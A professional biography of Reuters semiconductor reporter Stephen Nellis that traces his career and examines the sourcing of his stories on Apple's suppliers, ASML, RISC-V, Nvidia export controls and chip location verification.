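# Stephen Nellis: a professional biography of the Reuters semiconductor reporter

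## Who is Stephen Nellis, and how did he come to cover technology?

Stephen Nellis is an American technology journalist who covers the semiconductor industry for Reuters from San Francisco. He now writes mainly about the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, the companies that design them, especially Nvidia, and the rules on selling them to China. He came to the subject from a regional business weekly in Santa Barbara, California, where he reported on failing banks and local technology firms. Since leaving that paper in 2014, he has worked twice for Reuters and twice for The Information, a subscription technology news site in San Francisco.

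### Agency reporting and the chip trade

Reuters is a news agency with 2,600 journalists in nearly 200 locations, according to Hong Kong Free Press, which carries its work. It sells its reports to other outlets to republish, so a Reuters reporter's stories appear in many publications. In May 2021, for instance, the Australian trade site iTnews ran Nellis's stories about Apple and a new IBM chip, and it gave him an author page although he worked for Reuters.

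A beat is the subject or group of companies that a reporter covers continuously. A byline is the line naming who reported a story. At a news agency, it often lists several people without showing who did what, and it can leave out others who contributed. For example, the byline on *Nvidia gets Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales*, a Reuters report from March 2026, lists Karen Freifeld, Max A. Cherney and Liam Mo. Nellis appears only in the credit at the end of the text, second among four reporters.

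That report is also a sourced story, meaning it relies on people the reporters know but do not name. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said publicly that the company had licences covering many customers in China. An unnamed source told Freifeld and colleagues that Beijing had now given its approval too, while the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the specifics. Readers cannot question such a source, so they have to rely on the agency's record and on what named people confirm. Some confirmation came the same day, when CNBC reported that Huang had told it much the same thing.

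The H200 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a type of chip first made for video games that now handles most of the computation for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs its GPUs but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Nvidia needed permission from Washington to sell the H200 and from Beijing to deliver it, and waited months for both. Compliance has become a considerable undertaking, and Nvidia has announced that it is expanding the programmes that oversee the sale and use of its technology around the world.

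### The Pacific Coast Business Times

Nellis studied at the University of Missouri School of Journalism. While there, he won a statewide award for a feature about a prolific walnut gatherer, according to a profile The Information published when he first worked for that publication. He then spent seven years at the Pacific Coast Business Times, a weekly covering San Luis Obispo, Santa Barbara and Ventura counties, and became its technology editor in 2007.

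Nellis's technology beat at the Pacific Coast Business Times was broad. He led the paper's coverage of Amgen, the biotechnology company in Ventura County, and of venture capital and intellectual property law. He also wrote about software firms founded by students and chip companies nearly as old as the integrated circuit, so he covered semiconductors from the start, though only as one of several local industries. In his last weeks there, he wrote about News Corp.'s $950 million takeover of the property-listings company Move, a merger of two San Luis Obispo telephone and data firms with about 2,500 business customers between them, and a Santa Barbara startup whose software helped schools reach parents.

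Because the staff was small, he also covered other breaking news, which in 2010 and 2011 meant banking. In spring 2010 Pacific Capital Bancorp, the region's largest independent bank, announced a $500 million rescue that would give majority control to the Texas billionaire Gerald Ford. According to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, the paper published the details online within hours of the bank's briefing to shareholders. For the print edition, Nellis and his colleague Marlize van Romburgh reported that shareholders, lenders and the US Treasury would all bear some of the losses and share in the gains if the bank recovered.

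Four stories from that edition, dated 7 May 2010, won the paper a Sigma Delta Chi award, a national prize from the Society of Professional Journalists, for deadline reporting by a non-daily publication. Pacific Coast Business Times editor Henry Dubroff announced the award in *Award adds spark to our new ventures* (2011) and credited Nellis, van Romburgh and a former staff member, Tony Biasotti, as a team. He added that Nellis and van Romburgh had both just moved up to newsroom leadership posts. Nellis may have become senior editor then, a title that Chris Roush lists in *The Information hires Nellis to cover semiconductors and hardware* (2022).

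The next prize is less clearly documented. It came from a trip to San Luis Obispo on 18 February 2011, which Nellis and van Romburgh made on a hunch that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that takes over failed banks, was about to seize San Luis Trust Bank. When they stopped for coffee, they spotted the chief executive of another bank, First California. They followed him to San Luis Trust, where at five o'clock he announced that his bank was taking it over. Dubroff called the trip "a moonshot" in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Pacific Coast Business Times Wins Breaking News Award* (2012).

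The award came from the Society of American Business Editors and Writers, whose contest for work done in 2011 drew a record 1,030 entries, according to SABEW (2012). The Pacific Coast Business Times was one of three weeklies honoured for breaking news, but SABEW's *2011 Best in Business Honorees* names only van Romburgh on the winning entry. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that both reporters were at the scene, so Nellis very probably shared the work, but the society's list does not confirm an award to him.

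The Information later credited him with breaking-news awards from both societies and the Los Angeles Press Club for coverage of bank failures and wildfires. The Sigma Delta Chi award is the best supported, because his editor named him in print as one of the winners within days of the result. Talking Biz News also reported the award, but its account came from the paper too. The Press Club award is supported only by The Information's profile.

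### The farewell column

When Nellis left in October 2014, he wrote a signed column, *Nellis bids farewell with final thoughts about tech corridor*, dated 3 October. He argues in his own voice, which he rarely does in print, and most of the column is advice to the region he had covered.

He began with local governments, which in 2007, he wrote, had treated technology companies with indifference at best. By 2014 Santa Barbara and Goleta were competing for startups, Ventura was promoting a cheaper incubator with city backing, and officials in San Luis Obispo were calling him with tips about companies on the rise. He welcomed most of this, because the companies paid wages that could support a household and did little damage to the environment, but he was alarmed that officials might choose which firms to favour. "The only certainty in tech is that there will be losers," he wrote, and he wanted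 business leaders to make sure that governments understood it. He thought a strong cluster of companies mattered more than any single firm, because it would benefit the community for longer. His warning about losers came from watching local firms grow to hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and collapse a few years later, but he gave no example of a local government that had backed the wrong firm.

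Nellis joked that the Silicon Valley method for software companies had three steps: get a billion users, then a row of question marks, then massive profits. By his account, founders in the three counties did almost the reverse. They followed a school of thought that puts selling before designing and building, so they found a paying customer before spending much on the product and brought in revenue as early as they could. He thought the region should become known for this approach.

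Despite their early revenue, few of these companies had gone public. Nellis counted only three home-grown firms that had done so in his seven years: Inogen, Ceres and the chip designer Inphi. Only Inogen's shares had risen considerably above their opening price. Some of the biggest acquisitions had also gone badly, and he named the deals for the wind-turbine company Clipper Windpower and the software firm Eucalyptus Systems as ones that had failed or nearly failed. These results mattered because the region raised far more venture capital per head than its size would suggest, some of it from famous investors such as Benchmark and Kleiner Perkins, and most of the money went to a few large startups. He did not expect Silicon Valley or New York to take the region as seriously as locals did until more of those investments paid off through a public offering or a sale to a listed company.

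The figure of three depends on what "home-grown" means. Only weeks earlier the Pacific Coast Business Times had reported, in one of Nellis's last stories there, that Sientra, a Santa Barbara breast implant maker, planned to raise up to $86.2 million in the region's fourth offering announced that year. The same story listed Resonant, also of Santa Barbara, among the companies that had already completed their offerings, but the column did not count it. Nellis may not have considered Resonant home-grown, but he did not explain the omission. Including it would have raised the count to four in seven years, which would hardly have weakened his case.

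The rest of the column covered housing costs, which he called the region's main challenge, and farming and health care, two large industries that he thought technology had barely touched. He also praised San Luis Obispo, where California Polytechnic had begun to lose fewer graduates to bigger cities by bringing together its programmes for entrepreneurs. He ended by thanking the people who had patiently explained to him how startups and the technology sector worked, which was the closest he came to saying how he had learned the subject. He had a degree in journalism and learned about technology on the job, from the people he interviewed.

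### Between The Information and Reuters

In October 2014 he joined The Information, then a young startup itself. He stayed two years and covered Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Roush. These companies were far larger than any on the Central Coast except Amgen. He also wrote about national business and politics, including stories on how Walmart could compete with Amazon, the technology industry's hopes for a tax break on cash held abroad, and how Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump compared on technology policy.

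Nellis joined Reuters as a technology reporter in November 2016. Over the next five years he covered Apple and semiconductors, breaking news about Apple's car project and reporting on US efforts to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. An undated Talking Biz News notice said he had left Reuters for "a new challenge", and on 1 February 2022 Roush reported that The Information had rehired him to cover semiconductors and hardware. The site had assigned him to software and online retail in 2014, so he became a chip specialist during his years at Reuters. His stories after returning included Intel's plan to overtake TSMC, Apple's lawsuit against the chip startup Rivos and a possible wider US crackdown on Chinese chipmakers.

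He did not stay long at The Information, but the date of his return to Reuters is less certain than those of his other moves. Insurance Journal, a trade publication that had run one of his stories in August 2021, while he was at Reuters, ran another on 28 March 2023, about a US National Security Agency official's view of TikTok, and a third that December, on data breaches. The Information keeps its reporting for subscribers, so the 2023 stories are much more likely to have come from a news agency, which would put him back at Reuters by March 2023 at the latest. He probably returned sooner, because Reuters was publishing his reports on Nvidia before the end of 2022. If so, his second period at The Information lasted less than a year.

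Some online profiles still list his older job. The Information has two pages for him, one for "Steve Nellis" from his first period there and one for "Stephen Nellis" from his second. In March 2026, the second page still described him as the site's semiconductor reporter. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, also lists him as a writer at The Information. The site probably kept his page because it collects his articles, and nobody updated the text after he left. The Reuters credit on the H200 story, also from March 2026, is better evidence of where he was working, because a news agency writes a new credit for each report.

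## What did he cover before AI dominated the chip industry?

In his first period at Reuters, from 2016 to early 2022, Nellis wrote a great deal about Apple, much of it about how and where the company made its products. His chip stories from those years were also largely about manufacturing, and about the American effort to keep the best equipment away from China.

### Apple's suppliers in China

In the summer of 2019, the Trump administration was extending its tariffs on Chinese goods. A 15% tariff was due to start on 1 September for products such as smartwatches and wireless headphones, and on 15 December for the iPhone, Apple's biggest seller. On 28 August, Nellis (2019) reported in *Apple's data shows a deepening dependence on China* that new factories in India and Brazil had not made Apple any less reliant on Chinese ones.

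The main finding was that China's share of Apple's supplier locations rose from 44.9% in 2015 to 47.6% in 2019. Reuters calculated this from five years of lists published by Apple, leaving out the few locations without a specific address. Each list names Apple's top 200 suppliers by spending and gives their locations, more than 750 in all. The full text, which the Indian outlet NDTV ran, also covers the contract factories that assemble finished devices. Foxconn went from 19 locations in China to 29, and Pegatron from eight to 12. India went from none to three, but Apple used its Indian and Brazilian factories only to supply those two countries.

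Counting locations is a rough way to measure Apple's dependence on China. Apple does not disclose what it spends with each supplier, so a small workshop counts as much as a huge plant, and companies enter and leave the top 200 from year to year. The rise in China's share amounts to about 20 of 750 locations, which is good evidence that Apple had not reduced its dependence on China, but weaker evidence that it had grown. Apple declined to comment on the analysis. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, had told investors in July that he "wouldn't put a lot of stock into" speculation about moving production.

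Nellis explained the problem more simply a few days later in South Carolina Public Radio's *Apple's Challenge In China As Latest Tariffs Take Hold* (2019), where he described Apple as "kind of married to China". The company made more than 200 million devices a year but held only about five days' worth of stock at a time. Unsold stock costs money, so this speed was a large part of why Apple was so profitable, and he thought it would be hard to find outside China. Other phone makers could move to places like Vietnam more easily because they shipped far fewer phones. He added that the trade war had so far hurt Apple mainly by slowing the Chinese economy, since greater China brought in more than a fifth of its revenue. Apple had escaped many of the tariffs themselves, partly just by asking the government for exemptions.

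The December tariff on the iPhone never took effect, because Washington called it off after reaching a partial trade deal with Beijing. Apple did not move much of its production for the American market until Trump's second term. *Apple says most iPhones sold in US will be from India* (Mazumdaru, 2025) reported Cook's statement that most iPhones sold in the US would have India as their country of origin. That is a larger shift than Nellis thought likely in 2019, when he wrote that Indian or Vietnamese output would be small compared with Apple's total needs. His wider point about Apple's dependence on China has held up better, as the BBC's *Designed in US, made in China* still described the company as stuck there in 2025.

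### The car that Apple did not build

Nellis's best-known Apple story from these years relied almost entirely on unnamed sources, whereas the supplier story used public data. On 21 December 2020, *Apple targets car production by 2024 and eyes 'next level' battery technology* (Nellis, Shirouzu and Lienert, 2020) reported that Apple aimed to start producing a self-driving passenger car in 2024. Apple had begun designing a vehicle in 2014 under the name Project Titan, had at one point cut the project back to software, and had laid off 190 people from the team in 2019. According to two people familiar with the effort, it now planned a car for ordinary buyers. Google's sister company Waymo, by contrast, was running driverless taxis.

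A third person, who had seen Apple's battery design, told the reporters that it could "radically" cut the cost of batteries and increase the car's range. Battery packs normally hold many small cells inside pouches and modules, which take up room. Apple planned to use bigger cells without pouches or modules, leaving more space for the material that stores energy. It was also considering lithium iron phosphate, a battery chemistry that is less likely to overheat.

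Nobody had settled who would build the car. Apple had held talks with Magna, a contract manufacturer, but they had petered out. One source said an assembly plant would need to make at least 100,000 vehicles a year to be viable. Apple declined to comment. Nellis and his colleagues quoted only two people by name, both Apple investors who had doubts about the project and did not claim to know about it. Tesla's shares fell 6.5% that day, but it was also Tesla's first day in the S&P 500, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the story.

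Apple cancelled the project in 2024, the target year, without having sold a car. The cancellation does not make the report wrong, because Nellis and his colleagues described 2024 as a target and included a warning from two people that production could slip to 2025 or later. They also reported that Apple might retreat to making a driving system for another company's vehicle. Apple never confirmed the 2024 date, so it still depends on the report's unnamed sources. The battery claim is weaker because it came mostly from one enthusiastic source and there was never a product to test it against.

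### The lithography machine

The story most closely connected to Nellis's later work appeared on 6 January 2020. It was about a $150 million machine that the Dutch company ASML wanted to sell to a customer in China. ASML makes lithography equipment, which uses light to lay out a chip's circuits on a silicon wafer. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, generated by lasers and focused by giant mirrors, to lay out very narrow circuits, which make chips faster and more powerful. No other company makes EUV machines.

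Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, described how Washington tried to stop a sale that the Dutch government had licensed in 2018. American officials first looked for a way to block it outright. At the time, the United States could require its own licence for many high-tech goods made abroad if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell short of that threshold.

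The remaining option was to persuade the Dutch government. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government then decided not to renew ASML's licence.

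Alper and colleagues were reasonably cautious in writing that the pressure "appears to have worked". Several sources described the talks, but the account of the intelligence report came from one former American official. The best evidence on the licence was a public Dutch database, which showed that it expired unused on 30 June 2019 and was not replaced in the next eight weeks. The licence had lapsed before Rutte reached Washington, so his visit could have affected only the renewal. The White House and Rutte's office declined to comment. A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman said that granting such licences was up to the Dutch government alone. ASML confirmed only that it was waiting for a decision on a new request.

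The Nikkei Asian Review had already reported in November that the shipment was delayed, and Reuters added the American campaign behind the delay. Some later summaries left out the campaign. Fortune (2024), for example, attributed the end of EUV sales to China to US rules imposed in 2019. The Reuters account is more convincing because it explains why the American rules of the time did not cover the machine, and a public record supports what it reported about the Dutch licence.

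The dispute has since spread to ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The Netherlands introduced its own export controls, and by April 2024, Fortune reported, the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing equipment that Chinese firms had bought before those controls began. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reported that Rutte's successor, Dick Schoof, expected the same pressure from the new administration. In April 2026, the Republican chairman of the House China committee asked for curbs on deep-ultraviolet machines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

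AI is now a common reason for such controls, but the 2020 story by Alexandra Alper, Toby Sterling and Nellis did not mention it. They wrote that advanced chips were important for consumer electronics and military equipment. Alper worked on the story from Washington, Sterling from Amsterdam and Nellis from San Francisco, and Nellis's part in it is unclear because they shared the byline. The story gave him experience with a subject he would often return to, but it is unknown whether he had his own contacts in government by then.

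### RISC-V and the move to Switzerland

Export controls also worried the people who oversee RISC-V (pronounced "risk five"), an instruction set architecture developed at the University of California, Berkeley. An instruction set architecture specifies how software controls a processor. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that design general-purpose processors usually license one from Intel or the British firm Arm. RISC-V is an open standard, so anyone can use it without paying, but a company that adopts it still has to design the processor.

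In November 2019 Reuters reported that the foundation that oversees the standard would move from Delaware to Switzerland. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that foreign members feared political disruption, and she called the move an insurance policy. Two Republicans in Congress objected that the move would help China, while a lawyer for standards groups pointed out that American restrictions on American technology would apply wherever the foundation had its headquarters. Nellis may have written the report, but the copy in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, has no byline, so it is not enough to credit him.

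He was certainly covering the subject by October 2023, more than three years after the move. Reuters had just reported that a growing group of American lawmakers wanted export controls on RISC-V, because Chinese firms such as Huawei were using it alongside Qualcomm and Google. In *RISC-V group says restrictions on open technology would slow innovation*, Nellis (2023) reported Redmond's reply. She compared RISC-V to Ethernet, the standard that lets computers on a network communicate, and argued that a chipmaker could learn no more from the published standards than from a commercial supplier like Arm. She warned that restrictions would split the market into incompatible products. The article drew on a public blog post by Redmond, so it isn't evidence that Nellis had kept a private source from 2019. It does show how the subject had changed, because it mentioned AI as one of the uses for RISC-V,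 whereas the 2019 report had discussed chips for electronic devices in general.

CSET's analysis partly supports both sides. AI chips typically use instruction sets that their designers develop in-house, so RISC-V was not yet a way around the controls on them. It could become one if Washington extended its controls to general-purpose processors. But the organisation was already outside American jurisdiction, and the one clear option was to restrict American firms' participation, which might hurt them more than their Chinese rivals. Lawmakers have continued to raise the issue. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Mark Warner (2025) complained about the move to Switzerland and wrote that Chinese firms, including Huawei, now made up nearly half of the board. He asked officials to consider applying export rules to American companies' contributions.

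### Intel, Rivos and a wider crackdown

When Nellis went back to The Information in 2022, Intel became one of his regular subjects. Intel had long made its own chips, and its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, wanted it to catch up with TSMC in manufacturing technology and to make chips for other companies. Nellis reported Gelsinger's view that Intel could take the lead by 2024. According to the summary on Nellis's author page at The Information, Intel would have to run ahead of its own schedule while TSMC got no faster. Nellis also reported that Intel's manufacturing costs would squeeze its profit margins further before they improved. Intel had not overtaken TSMC when Gelsinger left the company in December 2024.

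Another of these articles, about Apple's lawsuit against Rivos, combined several of his older subjects. Rivos was a startup that designed RISC-V chips and employed 40 former Apple workers. Apple alleged that departing employees had taken trade secrets. The RISC-V standard was free to everyone, so the value lay in knowing how to build a good processor with it. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction, noting that firms compete on the technology they develop with RISC-V and keep it private. The lawsuit did not immediately put Rivos out of business. CSIS lists it with Google, Intel and Nvidia as a member of a RISC-V software project that started in May 2023.

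Nellis followed the ASML story with a report that Washington was considering a broader crackdown on Chinese chipmakers. The crackdown came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of both AI chips and the equipment for making them.

By then Nellis was already covering AI chips, but as one subject among many on a general hardware beat. He and Juro Osawa reported in an exclusive that a supposedly homegrown AI chip from a company known as China's "Little Nvidia" was not homegrown. He also examined why Qualcomm had failed to win Meta as the main customer for its AI chip, and reported that Nvidia was exploring the use of Intel's factories. His articles at The Information in the same months covered AMD's $1.9 billion purchase of the networking firm Pensando and a loophole in Apple's payment system in Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he covered the decisions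 by Intel, AMD and Dell to stop selling in Russia.

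## How did his beat come to centre on AI chips?

### Nvidia's revenue in 2016 and 2026

When Nellis joined Reuters in November 2016, Nvidia still earned most of its money from video gaming. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2017 Results*, published that month, lists quarterly revenue of $2,004 million, of which gaming brought in $1,244 million (62%) and data centres $240 million (12%). In the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue (93%).

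Nvidia's data centre revenue grew about 450-fold in ten years, while its revenue from everything else grew less than fivefold, from about $1.8 billion a quarter to $8.2 billion. Data centres also do work besides AI, so 93% is not an exact measure of Nvidia's AI sales, but AI is the main reason for the growth.

The change had already begun in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had nearly tripled in a year, thanks to a new chip that greatly sped up machine learning. GPUs suit this work because they are designed to draw games by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of points of the picture at once, and training an AI model also consists largely of simple arithmetic on huge tables of numbers. A year later, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia beats forecasts as sales of graphics chips for AI keep booming* (2017) also attributed the growth in data centres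 to machine learning, though gaming was growing strongly too.

In one of Nellis's stories, an analyst said in August 2022 that $400 million of threatened Chinese orders came to about 10% of Nvidia's data centre sales, which implies sales of roughly $4 billion a quarter. That was some 17 times the 2016 figure, and sales have since grown about another 27-fold. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and technology companies then began buying far more AI chips. Nellis already covered Nvidia before the boom, and the change in its business largely explains the change in his beat.

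### The August 2022 order

The analyst's estimate appeared in a story about export controls. On 31 August 2022, Nellis and Jane Lanhee Lee (2022) reported in *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips* that Washington had told Nvidia to stop exporting its A100 and H100 chips to China. The H100, Nvidia's new flagship, was still in development. The byline shows that Nellis was back at Reuters within seven months of the news that The Information had rehired him.

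Unlike the lithography story of 2020, this one relied on statements from the companies and officials themselves. Nvidia had announced the order and said officials wanted to keep the chips from military users in China. A spokesman for its rival AMD told Reuters that AMD had also received new licence requirements, which would stop exports of its MI250 chip but probably not of the older MI100. This showed that the government was restricting a class of chips, not just one company. The Commerce Department would not tell the reporters its criteria. In a note that September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) cited their story alongside Nvidia's filing.

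"Halt" in the headline slightly overstated the order, which imposed a licence requirement. Nvidia could still apply for permission to sell, and said it would seek exemptions. It also warned that the order might interfere with finishing the H100. Officials soon removed most of that risk. According to a later Nvidia filing quoted in PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*, they authorised the exports needed to develop the chip and let Nvidia fill orders for both models through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

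Nellis and Lee wrote that the order could cripple Chinese firms' ability to do advanced work such as image recognition. They were more cautious about the effect on Nvidia, quoting Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who thought the loss of sales was probably "manageable". Rasgon was right, given how much Nvidia has grown since. The warning about Chinese firms was too strong, partly because Nvidia soon had other chips to sell them.

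### Chips made to fit the rules

The October 2022 controls replaced these instructions to individual companies with a published rule. It covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. The second matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections make the chips spend more time waiting for each other's results.

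The rule applied only to chips that passed both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. For China, it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that exchanged data at less than the limit of 600 gigabytes a second (Fortune, 2023). Chinese customers could legally buy these chips, which did much the same calculations but worked together less efficiently. In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the data-speed threshold and set limits based on processing power, which also restricted the A800 and H800.

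### Finding chips after export

Tighter rules made smuggling more profitable, and in 2025 Nellis wrote several stories about attempts to detect it. The first was an exclusive on 5 May. In *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Nellis and Cherney (2025) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing a bill that would make regulators require a way to check where AI chips were after their sale and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster had worked as a particle physicist and had designed chips.

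The location check depends on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggled chip in Beijing cannot reply fast enough to pass for one in Singapore, as long as the server can tell that the reply came from that chip. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network traffic can also delay it.

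Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the reporters that the method would identify the country but not the building. He thought even this would help the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, because it had no idea which chips abroad to investigate. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be technically harder, and Foster said only that it was time to begin discussing it.

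The story was on the record except for the claim that Google already tracked its own AI chips in its data centres, which came from two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Google did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. Foster said that some credible reports of large-scale smuggling were not public, so readers could not check them.

Reuters revised the story after sending it out. The first version said that Singapore prosecutors had charged three Chinese nationals with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The later version, which Foster's office republished as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), said they had charged three people, only one of them Chinese. ThePrint, an Indian site that publishes Reuters stories automatically, still had the uncorrected version in August.

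Later in May, Nellis reported under his own byline that eight members of the House, four from each party, had introduced the Chip Security Act. He described its location-check requirement but did not mention the idea of disabling chips. He also wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule on the flow of AI chips around the world, but the Commerce Department had only announced that it would do so, and the formal repeal came in November 2026.

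The bill has moved slowly. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, unnamed sources expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office.

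Nvidia had meanwhile built similar technology. In May, Nellis and Cherney had noted that Nvidia said publicly it could not track its products after selling them. On 9 December 2025, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The article credits Nellis in San Francisco and Michael Martina in Washington. The software would time a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers and use the chip's "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing and can prove to a remote server that a chip is genuine.

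Nvidia published its own description the next day, and an updated story, The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), said the company had confirmed the technology. Nvidia's post described an optional service for monitoring the temperature, power use and errors of large groups of GPUs, but it mentioned location only as a way of grouping them on a dashboard. It added that Nvidia's GPUs contained no tracking hardware, "kill switches" or backdoors. The post confirms the software, but the explanation of how it would estimate a chip's location comes from an unnamed Nvidia official.

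Nvidia had reason to play the feature down. Demands in Washington for location checks had already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question the company about backdoors, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China. The software is of limited use against smugglers, because customers choose whether to install it and a smuggler would have no reason to. The Chip Security Act would make the checks compulsory.

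### The H200 and a Groq chip for China

In the week of the December report, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a better chip than the A100 and H100 covered by the 2022 order. Officials had previously refused licence applications for such chips unless there was a strong reason to approve them. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, they would consider each application separately if the exporter met conditions such as independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers had enough supply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

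That left Beijing, whose approval Freifeld and colleagues reported in March 2026 with Nellis's help. Their report also said that Nvidia was preparing a chip from Groq for the Chinese market. Groq was a startup that had licensed its technology to Nvidia the previous December. Its chips are for inference, the work an AI model does when it answers a question or carries out a task after training. The evidence varied considerably from one claim to the next:

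| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Washington had licensed H200 sales to China | Jensen Huang in public, and a filing by Nvidia |
| Nvidia had Chinese orders and was restarting production | Huang at a press conference |
| Beijing had approved sales to many customers | One unnamed source, and Huang's remarks to CNBC |
| Beijing had given four Chinese companies preliminary approval in January | An earlier Reuters report |
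| Nvidia was preparing a Groq chip for China | Two unnamed sources |
| The Groq chip was not a weakened version and would be available in May | One of those two sources |

The evidence is strongest for the American licences, but their size is unclear. Huang spoke of "many customers in China", whereas Nvidia had mentioned in a late-February filing a licence for "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers. Both could be true if Washington issued more licences in the following weeks. Beijing's approval was less certain than the headline suggested. A source at a Chinese company told the reporters that Nvidia had invited it to place orders, but the source did not know whether the government had given final approval.

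The Groq claims came only from unnamed people, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claims were technically plausible. That week Nvidia had shown products that combined Groq chips with its forthcoming Vera Rubin chips, which it could not sell in China. The source said the new variant could work with other systems, which a Chinese customer would need.

### Arguments over selling to China

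Critics of these sales argue that they would help China catch up in AI, according to Semafor's *Nvidia reportedly to sell AI chips to China* (2026). Foster had warned in May 2025 that China might use large arrays of chips to design weapons. Strong Chinese demand for the H200 supports the critics, because it suggests that domestic chips are not as good. Many in Congress agree. According to Lawfare, a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries. The weakness of the critics' case is that refusing to sell the chips does not keep them out of reach, since Chinese companies have also smuggled them or rented time on them abroad.

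Huang argued that shutting Nvidia out of China would only encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that it was better for Chinese researchers to build AI on American technology. Nvidia had a large financial interest in this argument, since China brought in $17 billion, or 13% of its sales, in the year to January 2025. There is also evidence for the argument, because Baidu and other large Chinese companies already make inference chips and are ready to take Nvidia's place. But Beijing held up H200 imports even after Washington had agreed to them, which suggests that it wants a domestic industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell.

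Huang's argument is strong if sales from Nvidia would considerably slow Chinese chipmakers' progress. If they would improve at about the same pace anyway, the sales mostly give China extra computing power in the meantime.

### Changes at Nvidia and in the rules in November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that he left after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia lost its leading advocate of sales to China, who also had close ties to Trump. Aditya Soni and Anhata Rooprai have the byline on Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

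Four days later the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Earlier controls covered chips shipped to China, but not chips that Chinese companies rented over the internet in countries such as Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November. The Korea Times version of Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) names no reporter, so it gives no basis for crediting Nellis.

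### His own views and Reuters' rules

In his reports on AI chips, Nellis does not give his own opinion on AI risk or on what the export rules should be. Reuters' Trust Principles, which date from 1941, commit the agency to independence and freedom from bias, and its clients include news outlets with very different politics. A Reuters reporter therefore has much less room for opinion in a news story than Nellis had in his 2014 farewell column.

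Nellis's reporting leaves out opinions but still involves some judgements. He and Cherney wrote, without attribution, that Nvidia's chips were critical for AI systems, including specialised ones "that can help craft biological weapons", which treats one of the more serious claims about AI risk as an established fact. They quoted three members of Congress and a policy expert who saw value in location checks, but no opponents, although Nvidia had the chance to comment. The December report on Nvidia's software was more balanced because it included China's suspicion of backdoors as well as Washington's worry about smuggling.
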